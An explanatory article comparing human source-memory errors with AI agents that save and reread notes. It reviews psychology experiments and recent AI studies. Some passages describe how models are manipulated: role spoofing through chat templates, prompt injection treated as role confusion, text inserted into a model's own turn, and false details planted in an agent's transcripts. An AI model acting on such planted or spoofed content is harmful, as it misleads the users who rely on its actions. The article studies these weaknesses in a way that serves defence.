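# Human Memory Errors as a Model for AI Agents That Reread Their Own Notes

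## How people and AI agents store what they believe

A memory error is a sincere report about the past that is wrong, either in its content or in where the person thinks it came from. Psychologists have produced such errors in the laboratory for decades. In the illusory truth effect, people tend to rate a statement as truer because they have encountered it before. In the misinformation effect, people report a false detail they encountered after an event as part of the event. People also often keep a belief after forgetting whether they observed it, heard it from someone, read it, worked it out or made it up.

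AI agents can make errors that look similar. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can search files, send commands and work on a task over many steps or sessions. Many agents save notes as they work, which developers usually call the agent's memory, and reread them in later sessions. A note may contain a guess or a stranger's claim from a web page, and an agent that rereads it may act on it as if someone had checked it. Whether research on human memory can help depends on how similar the two kinds of storage are, and they differ considerably.

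### Human remembering

Most psychologists now hold that people rebuild an event when they remember it. They have had reason to doubt that memory works like a recording since Frederic Bartlett's studies of 1932. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Constructive Memory* (Schacter, Norman and Koutstaal, 1998) describes how the rebuilding works. An experience leaves a pattern of features, including how things looked and sounded, what the person took them to mean, and what the person did. These features are stored in different parts of the brain, and no single place holds the whole record. Later, a cue reactivates a few of them, and activation spreads from those to the rest.

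People can recall a whole episode only if the brain bound its features together when it happened. If the binding was poor, they retrieve a fragment and cannot recollect how or when they acquired it. Even when the binding was sound, they may not be able to identify the source, because the bound features included too little information about it. When something comes to mind, the person still has to judge whether it is a memory, a fantasy or a passing thought, which is part of what psychologists call source monitoring.

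Reconstructing a memory takes less storage than keeping every detail. Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, built a computer model in which the hippocampus, a brain structure that people need for remembering recent events, keeps only the gist of an episode and the details that general knowledge would not have predicted. A language model stands in for the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and fills in the rest from its training. The model's recollections drifted towards what would be expected, much as human ones do. *Why might animals remember?*, a paper on memory in other species, warns against confusing reconstruction with unreliability, because a laboratory procedure that reliably induces errors does not show that memory is unhelpful in normal circumstances.

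People can remember a piece of information but lose track of its source within about a second. In *Rapid source forgetting across modalities* (Delooze, Guitard and colleagues, 2024), volunteers saw a colour word in black letters and a coloured square, one after the other, each for about a sixth of a second. They had to judge whether the two colours matched, and over 48 trials they were wrong only about 4 percent of the time. They then got a surprise question about the colour of the square. When the word and the square had differed and the square had come second, 60 percent answered wrongly, and most of those gave the colour of the word. They had remembered both colours but not which one belonged to the square. When the square had come first, only about one in ten answered wrongly, perhaps because people who can't remember the source tend to choose the first item. On later trials, when volunteers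 could expect the question, errors fell to about 6 percent. The groups were small, at 20 people each, but the result closely repeats that of an earlier team. That team suspected that people don't store whether a colour appeared as a word or a square unless they expect to need it, which would make "forgetting" a slightly inaccurate term.

According to research reviewed in *Control the source*, damage to the frontal lobes tends to impair memory for the source of an item while leaving memory for the item itself nearly intact, and old age has a similar effect. *Assumptions behind scoring source versus item memory* adds that the pattern depends on the kind of source.

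### One cycle of an agent

A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, which are numbers that ordinary use does not change. Any other information it uses must be in its context window, which is all the text it can read at one time, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, the files it has opened, and its own output so far. Anthropic tells users of its coding agent, Claude Code, that every session begins with a fresh context window. If such an agent starts a new session on Tuesday, it has access to what it did on Monday only if some text from Monday goes back into the window.

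In an invented example, a company asks an agent to plan a security update for one of its servers, and the right update depends on which version of a program the server runs. The system described in Anthropic's *Memory tool* automatically instructs the model to check its notes before doing anything else. Because the model cannot open the files itself, it requests them, and the developer's application places their contents in the context window. The agent in this example has no notes yet, so it reads the user's request and a manual.

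The agent then sends commands, gets results back and writes out its plans in between. At some point it needs the version number. It could query the server, but instead it writes that the version is probably 4.2, because the manual's examples use 4.2, and carries on. This is a guess only in the sense that the model produced the number without looking it up.

The same automatic instruction includes a warning that the model may lose its context window at any moment, along with any progress it has not recorded. So the agent next writes the line "Server runs version 4.2" to a file, leaving out the word "probably."

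Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, put the saving step into a formula:

$m_{t+1} = L_M(m_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$

The new memory is a function of the old memory $m_t$, the agent's latest action $a_t$ and the observation that follows, $o_{t+1}$. Actions include generating text as well as using tools, so both the model's own words and a server's reply can end up in the notes. The formula doesn't require the notes to distinguish between them.

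Some systems attach information to their notes. Claude Code gives each note a type (about the user, feedback, the project, or where to look things up) and can add the time it was written. Neither is a source label, which records where the content came from and whether anybody checked it. A later reader could tell from the timestamp that the version note was a week old, but not that it began as a guess.

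As notes pile up, a model occasionally condenses the older ones and the transcript, which is the full record of what the agent read, wrote and did in a session, into new notes. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job that takes one set of notes and 1 to 100 past transcripts and produces a separate, reorganised set. It merges duplicates and replaces contradicted entries with the latest value, which may not be the best supported. If the agent had read the true version off the server in June and guessed 4.2 in July, such a rule could favour the guess. The job leaves the original notes unchanged, so a person can compare the two sets and discard the new one. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a similar background process for the coding agent Codex. It stores supporting evidence from earlier sessions alongside the summaries, and users can set it to skip sessions that drew on web searches or other outside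 material.

Agents with limited room for notes have much to gain from rewriting them. *Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) tested an agent over ten simulated days of conversation, with a cap on the size of its notes. With nightly rewrites, the agent correctly answered 76 percent of the answerable questions about those days at the end, compared with 14 percent when its notes were simply the most recent stretch of conversation. But frequent rewriting can do harm. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 distilled lessons from correct solutions to 19 puzzles it had already solved without notes, updating the lessons after every puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. When it distilled lessons from all 19 solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle.

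A week later, somebody asks the agent to install the update. The new session's context window contains none of the earlier conversation, and the program loads notes into it. Claude Code, for instance, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index, whichever comes first, and the model opens other files when it needs them. The note about version 4.2 is now in the context window with the user's request, so the agent picks the update for 4.2, but the server runs 3.9. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a false item in memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything.

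After a week, the text of the note is unchanged, and so are the agent's weights. The agent has not learned "4.2" the way it learned English, so if somebody deletes the line, later sessions will start without it. In Spens and Burgess's model of the brain, by contrast, replayed memories retrain the network itself.

Systems differ in how long they keep transcripts. Anthropic's platform for hosted agents keeps them until the customer deletes them, whereas Claude Code deletes old ones after a set period and keeps the notes. Researchers sometimes design agents to lose the original text. A prompt in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tells the model that its notebook is all it will remember and that the conversations will be gone. In *Use and Disuse* (2026), where new notes replace the original text, the prompt requires every conclusion to include its evidence. If the transcript of the server session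 is deleted, nobody can go back and find the "probably" in it, and the guess looks exactly like a checked fact.

### A test for the comparison

A human engineer might make the same mistake, guessing the version on a Monday and feeling sure of it a week later. Three questions help compare her with the agent: is the outcome the same, is the cause the same, and does the same remedy work?

This kind of human error carries over to agents in outcome but not in cause. The engineer and the agent both install the wrong update because they rely on a number nobody checked, but different mechanisms produce the mistake. The engineer's brain kept the number but lost, or never stored, the fact that she had guessed it. The agent's model had that fact in its context and left it out of the file. The remedies also differ. A colleague could ask the engineer how she knows the number, which might remind her that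 she guessed it. The same question can't recover anything the agent's notes leave out. If the transcript survives, though, the agent can open it and find the exact sentence, which no engineer can do with her own past.

AI systems can lose abilities for different reasons, which call for different remedies. When developers train a model on new tasks, it often gets worse at earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. They counter it by continuing to train the model on the old tasks or by limiting how much its weights change. The agents that Zhang and colleagues studied also lost abilities, but their weights and tasks stayed the same. Repeatedly rewriting their notes caused the loss, so the team recommends keeping the raw records and rewriting the notes less often.

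One objection to this comparison is that psychological terms suggest psychological mechanisms. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) calls the scheduled rewriting of notes "dreaming", and Lin and colleagues trace many agent errors to the agent's "own cognitive processes". Readers may then expect an agent to have memory traces that fade or to be suggestible like a human witness, and look for the wrong remedies.

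Philosophers of memory strengthen the objection. *Remembering the Personal Past* sets out the causal theory, on which genuine remembering requires a trace that has lasted without a break since the event and that helps to produce the recollection. Someone who merely picks up the fact again has relearned it. An agent that opens a file seems closer to a person reading an old diary. If the file itself counts as the trace, then diaries count as memory too, and the word "memory" carries little information about mechanism. Similar outcomes can also hide different causes in people. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* describes how the philosopher Sarah Robins sorts memory errors by cause. Experimenters can induce people to remember getting lost in a shopping mall as children when no such thing happened, or to remember a word that was missing from a list of related words. Robins classes the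 mall story as confabulation, because it does not draw on retained information from such an event, and the missing word as misremembering, because that error depends on having retained the list.

The objection is strong against inferring a cause from an outcome, but much weaker against measuring the outcome, which an experimenter can do without assuming any cause. Biologists already work this way. Bumblebees make errors that resemble those of people who combine parts of different memories. *The constructive nature of memories in insects* reports this resemblance but states that more evidence is needed before concluding that bees rebuild their memories too.

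Zou did much the same with an agent. In some runs, Zou planted plausible wrong details in the transcripts before the nightly rewrite, and the agent stored them as fact, which resembles the misinformation effect. Zou also gave the agent lists of related words with an obvious word missing. In the classic version of this test, people claim to remember the missing word about as often as the real ones. The agent never did. Zou's explanation is that an agent cannot read back a word that never went into its notes. The experiment covered only one model and three simulated histories, but anyone who assumed from the planted details that the agent's memory works like a person's would have wrongly expected it to claim the missing words too.

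## How people judge where a memory came from

When a colleague asks the engineer how she knows the version number, she has to work out the answer, because nothing in her memory marks the number as a guess. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the best-known account of how people do this, the source monitoring framework.

### From features to a source

On this account, people infer a memory's source from the features that come to mind, because memories aren't labelled with their source. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, list four kinds of feature: place and time; sensory detail such as colour or pitch; meaning and emotion; and traces of mental operations such as reasoning. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that it came from the radio.

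People infer where a memory came from using their expectations of what memories from each source are like. Memories of real events usually contain more detail about how things looked and where and when they happened, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. *Brain mechanisms of reality monitoring* (Simons, Garrison and Johnson) quotes people who relied on each clue. One trusted a memory because it included what the dentist's office looked like. Another recognised an idea as their own because they remembered the train of thought that led to it.

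If the engineer had read the number off the server, she might remember typing the command and seeing the reply. If she had guessed it, she might remember looking at the manual's examples and settling on one.

People make most of these judgments quickly and without deliberation, but sometimes they reason more slowly. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring*, describe someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that day. People are more likely to check a memory this way when a mistake would have serious consequences.

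People can make mistakes at each step, starting when the event happens. If they divide their attention or focus on their own emotions, they store fewer of the details that would later identify the source. Stored details can also mislead, because some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. People make more errors as the possible sources become more alike. The misinformation effect is one example of people confusing two sources.

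Expectations also cause errors. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of people who decide that they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. They can decide this without remembering anything about reading it. This inference works well as long as newspapers print what readers expect.

Quick judgments go wrong more often when people are distracted, short of time or willing to accept weak evidence. Slow reasoning can correct them, but it relies on other memories and beliefs, which may also be wrong. If the person at the party has misremembered the date of Frank's trip, a careful check will lead them to reject a true memory.

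*The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory* (Mitchell and MacPherson, 2017) reviews evidence that true and false memories typically arise from the same processes. In one brain-imaging study it describes, people who named the wrong source showed activity that matched the source they named. False memories contain less sensory detail on average, according to Johnson and Mitchell, but that isn't enough to tell whether a particular memory is true.

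### Telling thoughts from perceptions

Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that separates what a person perceived from what they produced themselves. Johnson explains in *Reality Monitoring* that she came to study it after she and John Bransford read people short stories, including one in which a spy throws a secret document into a fireplace. Listeners later reported hearing that the spy burned the document, which the story only implied. Johnson wondered what keeps people from losing touch with reality altogether if they add so much to what they hear.

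An early experiment in *Fact and fantasy* (Johnson, Taylor and Raye, 1977) measured how much thinking of something makes it seem like something seen. Students worked through booklets in which ten study pages alternated with ten test pages. Study pages paired words with cues, such as category names. Test pages gave only the cues, and students wrote down the words from memory. Each of the 36 words came up for study two, five or eight times and for recall two, five or eight times, with every combination represented. Afterwards, 20 students estimated how often each word had come up for study, and another 20 estimated how often it had come up for recall.

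The more often students had recalled a word, the more often they believed they had studied it. Judging by the variances in the paper, the number of recalls affected these estimates more than the actual number of presentations did. That comparison is not quite fair, because students had three seconds for each recall but only two for each presentation, and only recall required a response. Extra presentations also raised students' estimates of how often they had recalled a word.

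The students saw each word again when they wrote it down, so they might have been counting those sightings as times they had studied it. A second experiment, with ten students in each of four groups, tested this possibility by having one group recall the words silently and tick a box to show whether they had succeeded. Silent recall still raised students' estimates of how often they had studied a word, though by less than written recall did.

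The students still distinguished between studying a word and recalling it, since actual recalls affected their estimates of recall more than their estimates of study. If they had kept only one running total for each word, the two groups in the first experiment would have given the same pattern of answers. *Dissociativity, imagery vividness, and reality monitoring* supported the main finding with 220 people, who viewed slides of common objects and also imagined them.

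Later experiments varied the clues directly. In *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice*, Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988) had participants hear some words and imagine others. Participants found it harder to tell the two apart when they had imagined the words in the speaker's voice than in their own. According to research that Garrison and colleagues review, the more mental effort people put into producing a word or an image, the better they later recognise it as their own.

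Garrison and colleagues gave 45 adults familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", sometimes leaving out the second word for them to supply. Participants then said each pair aloud or silently to themselves. In the test, they were given the first word again and judged whether they had perceived its partner, imagined it, or never encountered the pair. They recognised about 90 percent of the pairs they had completed themselves and 83 percent of those they had perceived in full. They identified the source less accurately for pairs they had heard than for pairs they had seen, perhaps because inner speech resembles real speech more closely than mental pictures resemble sight. Speaking the pairs aloud improved accuracy.

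People in this experiment mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse, as healthy people generally do. One explanation is that people expect to remember producing something themselves, so when they don't, they conclude that it came from outside. Psychologists call this the "it had to be you" effect. An engineer who reasons this way would conclude that she had read something she had actually guessed, if she had forgotten making the guess.

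Healthy people vary widely in reality monitoring, the ability to tell whether a memory came from perception or imagination, and some perform close to chance. Simons and colleagues surveyed 20 studies of people with schizophrenia, 19 of which found impaired reality monitoring. In four of the studies, the patients recognised old items normally and had trouble only remembering where the items came from, much like people with frontal lobe damage.

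### Names that become famous overnight

Familiarity is an especially misleading clue, because people can feel that they have met something before without knowing where. *All Publicity is Good Publicity*, by Simons and Chabris, describes the best-known demonstration, a 1989 study by Larry Jacoby, Colleen Kelley, Judith Brown and Jennifer Jasechko. College students read a list of names of people who weren't famous, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. They then judged which names were famous on a longer list that included both these names and those of real celebrities. Students who judged the longer list right away knew that Weisdorf wasn't famous, but those who judged it 24 hours later were a little more likely to say he was.

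A companion paper, *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized* (Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley, 1989), produced the effect without the overnight wait. Forty students read 40 non-famous names aloud. Half gave the names their full attention, while the other half also listened to a stream of digits and pressed a key whenever they heard three odd numbers in a row. The experimenters then told everyone that all the names they had read were non-famous, so anyone who remembered reading a name could be certain it was not famous. They mixed 30 of these names with 30 new non-famous names and 60 famous ones.

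Students who had paid full attention judged 19 percent of the names they had read to be famous, compared with 31 percent of the new non-famous names. They evidently remembered many of the names from the list and ruled them out. The distracted students did the reverse, judging 27 percent of the names they had read to be famous and 17 percent of the new ones. In a separate test, they identified only 30 percent of the names from the list, while the students who had paid attention identified 63 percent. Reading a name had made it more familiar to both groups, but the distracted students were less likely to remember that it was familiar because they had read it.

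Distraction during the fame test had a similar effect. Students who listened to digits while judging fame judged 28 percent of the names they had read earlier to be famous, compared with 14 percent of the new non-famous names. For students who could concentrate, the figures were 13 and 18 percent. Jacoby and colleagues conclude that recollecting a source takes attention, but familiarity affects judgments without it. They compare the result to the sleeper effect, in which a message from an unreliable source gains influence after a delay.

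The design encouraged people to rely on familiarity, which limits how far the numbers apply elsewhere. The experimenters chose celebrities whom only 60 to 70 percent of students could identify as famous, and told the students they would not have to explain what anyone was famous for. In the last experiment, they also excluded 11 people who had missed too many of the digit targets. These 11 made fame judgments similar to those of the students who could concentrate, perhaps because they had neglected the digits to keep checking their memories.

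### Unintended plagiarism

People can also mistake someone else's idea for their own, which psychologists call cryptomnesia or unconscious plagiarism. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy designed the standard experiment in 1989. According to a summary quoted by The Marginalian (2014), groups of four students took turns naming examples of categories. Each student then tried to recall their own examples, and afterward to think of others that nobody had mentioned. When recalling their own examples, 75 percent of students included at least one that belonged to someone else, and when thinking of new ones, 70 percent included at least one that had already been given. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) puts the rate at 3 to 9 percent of cases. The figures are compatible because someone who gives many answers needs to make only one error to count among the 75 percent.

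The rate of plagiarism depends heavily on the task. Marsh and Bower (1993), in *Eliciting cryptomnesia*, had people take turns with a computer partner to find words in puzzles, and observed substantially more plagiarism than Brown and Murphy had. Some errors in such experiments may not be sincere. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out that Brown and Murphy required people to give as many answers as they had originally produced. People who couldn't remember enough of their own answers may have filled the gaps with ones they suspected were not theirs.

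Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, avoided this problem by letting people leave blanks and telling them not to guess. Groups of four students invented unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Immediately afterwards, they wrote down three improvements to each idea in one set, imagined the ideas in a second set, and did nothing with a third. Each set had four of a student's own ideas and 12 of other people's. A week later, 27 students tried to recall only their own ideas.

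On average, students claimed as their own 0.26 ideas per student from other people's ideas that had received no further attention, 0.50 from those they had imagined, and about 1.4 from those they had improved. Imagining and improving both helped students remember their own ideas, so better memory can't explain why they took credit for more of the improved ones. More than a third of the improved ideas that students claimed were someone else's, compared with roughly 15 percent for the other two treatments.

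The source monitoring framework offers a good explanation of why people plagiarise ideas they have improved. Improving an idea takes the same kind of mental work as inventing one, so it leaves the traces that people use to identify their own ideas. Perfect and Stark tested a rival explanation, that people adopt these ideas because they have tailored them to their own lives. Students improved some ideas for their own use and others for use by someone over 65, and plagiarised both kinds equally often. In the same laboratory's earlier experiments, paying people to avoid plagiarism did not remove the effect of improvement.

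Hollins and colleagues had people produce ideas in pairs and then recall either their own ideas or their partner's. People credited their own ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's, although the word "plagiarism" suggests that people mainly err in their own favour. Both errors increased after a delay. In one experiment, people reported everything that came to mind and marked which ideas fitted the request. The increase with delay came entirely from people becoming worse at rejecting the wrong ideas, which did not come to mind more often.

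### Separating memory from bias

A count of errors can't show whether someone has a poor memory for sources or prefers one answer. Someone who answers "I saw it" to everything will be right about everything they saw but wrong about everything they imagined. Researchers often separate memory from this preference with signal-detection theory, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty.

Suppose that people judge whether they saw or imagined each of a set of pictures. Let $H$ be the share of seen pictures that a person calls "seen", and $F$ the share of imagined pictures that they also call "seen". Then

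$d' = z(H) - z(F)$

$c = -\frac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The measure $d'$ (pronounced "d prime") describes how well the person tells the two sources apart, with 0 meaning not at all. The measure $c$, for criterion, is negative for someone who leans towards answering "seen", positive for someone who leans towards "imagined", and 0 for someone who leans neither way. Both formulas assume that the evidence for each source follows a normal curve of the same width.

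In a hypothetical test, Anna and Ben each judge 100 pictures they saw and 100 they imagined. Anna calls 80 of the seen pictures and 20 of the imagined ones "seen", so her $d'$ is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 and her $c$ is 0. Ben calls 93 of the seen pictures and 42 of the imagined ones "seen". His $d'$ is 1.48 − (−0.20) = 1.68, so he can tell the two kinds apart as well as Anna can. But his $c$ is −0.64, which reflects a bias towards answering "seen", and he mistakes imagined pictures for seen ones about twice as often as she does. A better memory would not remove this bias, so he needs a stricter standard for calling a picture "seen".

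The same formulas apply to judgments of fame. In another experiment, Jacoby and colleagues had students read both famous and non-famous names before the test. The table shows the results for students who paid full attention, with $d'$ and $c$ calculated from the group averages. Here a lower $c$ means a stronger tendency to answer "famous".

| Names in the fame test | Famous names called famous | Non-famous names called famous | $d'$ | $c$ |
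|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not read earlier | 49% | 13% | 1.10 | 0.58 |
| Read earlier | 66% | 25% | 1.09 | 0.13 |

Reading the names did not change how well students could tell celebrities from strangers, but it made them much more likely to call either famous. The change in $c$ probably reflects greater familiarity with the names they had read, rather than a decision to relax their standards. The formula gives the same result in both cases, provided that every name a student has read becomes more familiar by the same amount. But the test mixed old and new names, so students could have applied a laxer standard to the old names only by first recognising them.

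People sometimes change their standards. In the experiment where all the names on the first list were non-famous, the distracted students accepted 49 percent of the celebrities as famous and the other students accepted 62 percent, although the two groups' $d'$ did not differ reliably. Jacoby and colleagues suspect that the distracted students had become cautious because they knew they remembered the list poorly. Their caution reduced false alarms for new names but did not stop the names they had read from seeming more famous. In a similar experiment with a delay of one or two days, Banaji found that people applied a lower criterion to familiar men's names than to familiar women's names.

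Favouring one source can also be reasonable. Hollins and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which people worked in groups and often credited their own ideas to others. Each person had produced only a minority of the ideas, so "someone else" was the best guess whenever memory failed. When people had produced a larger share, they claimed more of other people's ideas and credited fewer of their own to others. Hollins and colleagues had people work in pairs to remove this influence.

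### How the question changes the answer

Even when an item can have only two sources, asking about one of them can produce more accurate answers than asking about the other. Dobbins and McCarthy (2008), in *Cue-framing effects in source remembering*, attribute this to a shortcut in which people tend to treat recognising an item as evidence for whichever source the question names.

People usually remember words they made up better than words they read. They say yes to the strongly familiar words when asked "Did you make this up?", and are mostly right. They are tempted to say yes to the same words when asked "Did you read this?", which leads to errors. Dobbins and McCarthy tested this explanation for the difference between the two questions by having people study some items repeatedly, which changed how well they recognised them. The difference changed as their model had predicted, though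 they allow that people also search their memories differently depending on the question.

If a colleague asks the engineer "Did you read that version number somewhere?", the engineer may therefore say yes just because the number is familiar. "Did you read it or guess it?" should be safer, since the number would feel familiar either way. But naming the possible sources does not always help. According to Perfect and Stark, people who have improved someone else's idea still tend to claim it as their own when a test asks them directly who came up with it.

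Some questions about where a memory came from have no single correct answer. *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* gives the example of someone who watches a weather report and comes to believe that it will rain tomorrow. They inferred this from the map and the presenter's words, so they could truthfully name the map, the presenter or their own inference as the source.

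## How a language model judges who said something

People have to infer where a memory came from, because memories have no labels. A language model has an advantage, because the program that runs it labels every turn of a conversation with its speaker. But models also judge from the wording, and many do poorly when researchers ask them who produced a passage, even if the labels are in the context window.

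### Turn markers and wording

A model receives a conversation as a single stream of tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program formats this stream using a chat template, a set of rules that puts special tokens around each message and a label for the speaker's role at the start. The role may be the user, the system (the developer's instructions), the assistant (the model itself) or a tool, such as a program that opens files. These markers are reliable because a special token can't occur inside a message. If somebody types the same characters, the program turns them into ordinary tokens. A model could therefore identify the role behind any passage by finding the special token that opened the message and reading the label after it.

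Wording also helps indicate who said something, since users tend to write short requests and tools often return structured data. In ordinary conversations, the wording and the role markers agree, so a model trained on them can learn to identify roles by either one and doesn't have to rely on the markers. Edelman and colleagues found that the models they tested relied partly on wording, some more than others.

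Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that wording alone can be enough for a model to judge who said something. When they deleted every role marker from a conversation about gardening, one model's internal representation of which passages were its own reasoning hardly changed. People similarly infer the source of a memory from its features.

### A human memory test for models

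Psychologists often test reality monitoring with pairs of words. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted this test for six open-weight models. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, and the other two were Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. On each trial, the model received either a complete pair or a first word followed by a blank. It copied the second word if there was one and otherwise made one up. Later it had to label the second word "external" if it had been supplied or "internal" if the model had made it up.

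In the first experiment, the models judged each pair straight away, either in the same reply or a few turns later. All six recognised every one of their own words, but their results for supplied words varied. Llama 3.3 identified 94 percent of the supplied words when it did everything in one reply and 100 percent over several turns. The smallest Gemma model identified only 48 percent over several turns.

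The models' perfect score for their own words is less impressive than it looks, because each model had only just written the word and could find it in the earlier text. Several models also labelled many supplied words as their own, so part of the score may reflect a bias towards that answer.

Some of the errors on supplied words began as copying errors. When the smallest Gemma model did everything in one reply, it miscopied 63 percent of the supplied words. If a model replaces a supplied word with one of its own, "internal" is arguably the right answer. But miscopying can't explain all the errors. When the task was spread over several turns, the same model copied about 90 percent of the supplied words correctly, yet it identified the source of only 54 percent of those.

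The second experiment added a delay. Each model first worked through 10 or 20 pairs, half of them complete and half with a blank. Then it saw only the first word of each pair and had to identify where the second had come from. It did this 200 times in each condition. In some conditions, the program showed the model after every trial whether its answer was correct.

Without this feedback, the models were right about 76.3 percent of the supplied words but only 38.5 percent of their own, which reverses the earlier result. The measures $d'$ and $c$ help show why. Let $H$ be the share of supplied words that the models called supplied, 0.763, and let $F$ be the share of their own words that they also called supplied, which is 1 − 0.385 = 0.615. Then

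$d' = z(0.763) - z(0.615) = 0.717 - 0.293 \approx 0.42$

$c = -\frac{1}{2}\,(0.717 + 0.293) \approx -0.51$

A $d'$ of 0.42 means the models could barely tell the two kinds of word apart. The negative $c$ means they leaned towards "someone else said it", an answer they gave for about 69 percent of the words, although only half were supplied. (Ranjan and colleagues count "internal" as the answer to detect, so in their terms the same lean has a positive sign.) The table also includes the results with feedback, with $d'$ and $c$ again calculated from the averages.

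| Delayed test | Supplied words called supplied | Own words called supplied | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 61.5% | 0.42 | −0.51 |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 43.3% | 0.33 | 0.00 |

On average, feedback removed the lean but did not help the models tell the sources apart.

Individual models differed widely from these averages. When Ranjan and colleagues calculated $d'$ separately for each run, most models scored close to 0 without feedback, while Llama 3.3 averaged 2.01 with 10 pairs and 1.62 with 20. One of the larger Gemma models labelled all its own words as supplied in 376 of 400 runs. Feedback raised Llama 3.3's score with 10 pairs to 2.28, but the smallest Gemma model's score fell to −0.95, meaning it tended to give the opposite of the right answer. On a six-point scale, the models were on average equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong,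 so their confidence did not help to identify mistakes.

Ranjan and colleagues relate the advantage for supplied words to the source monitoring framework, in which memories of things people perceived include more detail about how those things looked or sounded. The $d'$ scores make this connection hard to accept for most of the models, because a bias towards answering "supplied" would produce the same advantage.

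It is also unclear whether the models had forgotten anything. The word pairs and the test were in the same conversation, and the user's turn contained a blank wherever the model had made up a word, so a person reading the transcript could have answered every question correctly. However, the team left the maximum context length at the software's default, so the program may have dropped the earliest turns from some of the longer conversations. If it didn't, the models failed to use a record they still had, which is a different problem from the one people have.

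People are also biased towards attributing words to an outside source, as volunteers were in a very similar task run by Garrison and colleagues. The bias was about equally strong whether they had seen or heard the words, and whether they had spoken or only thought them. But people in such studies score well above chance. The usual explanation for the bias is that people expect to remember the effort of producing something. That also has no obvious counterpart in a model whose context window contains the words it produced but no record of effort. So although the outcomes are similar, there is little reason to assume a shared cause.

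The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and none is among the leading models of 2026. A larger model might do much better, as Llama 3.3 did, but Llama 4 did not, even though it has more parameters in total.

### Newer models

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether several more capable models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, can detect text in their own turn that they did not write. The turn marker is misleading in this test, so a model can succeed only by using other clues.

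One experiment used harmless choices, such as whether the model would rather have indie games or blockbuster games. The team kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's turn, then asked the model whether someone else had written any of the earlier text. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9 and 35 percent of these insertions, depending on where the text was. It never disowned text that it had written. Its average accuracy on the two kinds of text was 55 to 68 percent, where 50 percent is chance.

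The wording of the question made a large difference. With the most helpful prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 95 percent of the passages inserted into its reasoning. Warning models in advance that somebody might have inserted text also helped, but it led them to mistake more of their own writing for inserted text.

Style was a major clue to whether reasoning had been inserted. Anthropic's models were much more likely to identify inserted reasoning as foreign when a different model had rephrased it, and they noticed it less often when the team had used examples of their own answers to imitate their style.

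The results were less consistent when the researchers used long transcripts of realistic work. Claude Opus 4.5 distinguished its own transcripts from other models' fairly well when the task was fixing software, but was close to chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 did better on the chats than on the software. Some models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a software transcript as their own if the work had succeeded. Hidden formatting also influenced the answers. The testing software had added invisible tags to some of GPT-5.2's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited those tags as evidence that it had not written the messages.

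Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to nearly every software transcript, including most of the successful ones it had produced itself. This is an extreme form of the bias in the word-pair test. But on the harmless choices, Claude Opus 4.5 made the opposite error and accepted most of the text it hadn't written as its own. The direction of error therefore depends on the model, the material and the question, as it partly does in people, and models don't share a general tendency to credit their words to someone else.

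Models also rarely raise the matter unprompted. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced turns in existing conversations and simply asked 14 models to continue. Only the two Claude Opus models remarked that a turn was not theirs, and they seldom did. Nobody asks a working agent who wrote each passage, so detection rates from experiments that do ask probably overstate how often it would notice.

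### How models represent their own messages

A model's answers alone can't show whether it fails to register whose turn it is reading or registers this but doesn't use it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, examined the internals of 25 open-weight models from 14 developers. They put each of 150 short, neutral descriptions in an assistant turn, a user turn and a system turn. The wording stayed the same, so only the turn marker could indicate the author. Because the researchers wrote all the descriptions, a model's "own" message in this study means one that the marker assigns to it.

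A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. Li and colleagues measured how far apart these numbers were when the same text appeared in different turns. Let $D_{US}$ be the distance between the user and system versions, and let $D_{AU}$ and $D_{AS}$ be the distances from the assistant version to each of them. Then

$R = \dfrac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$

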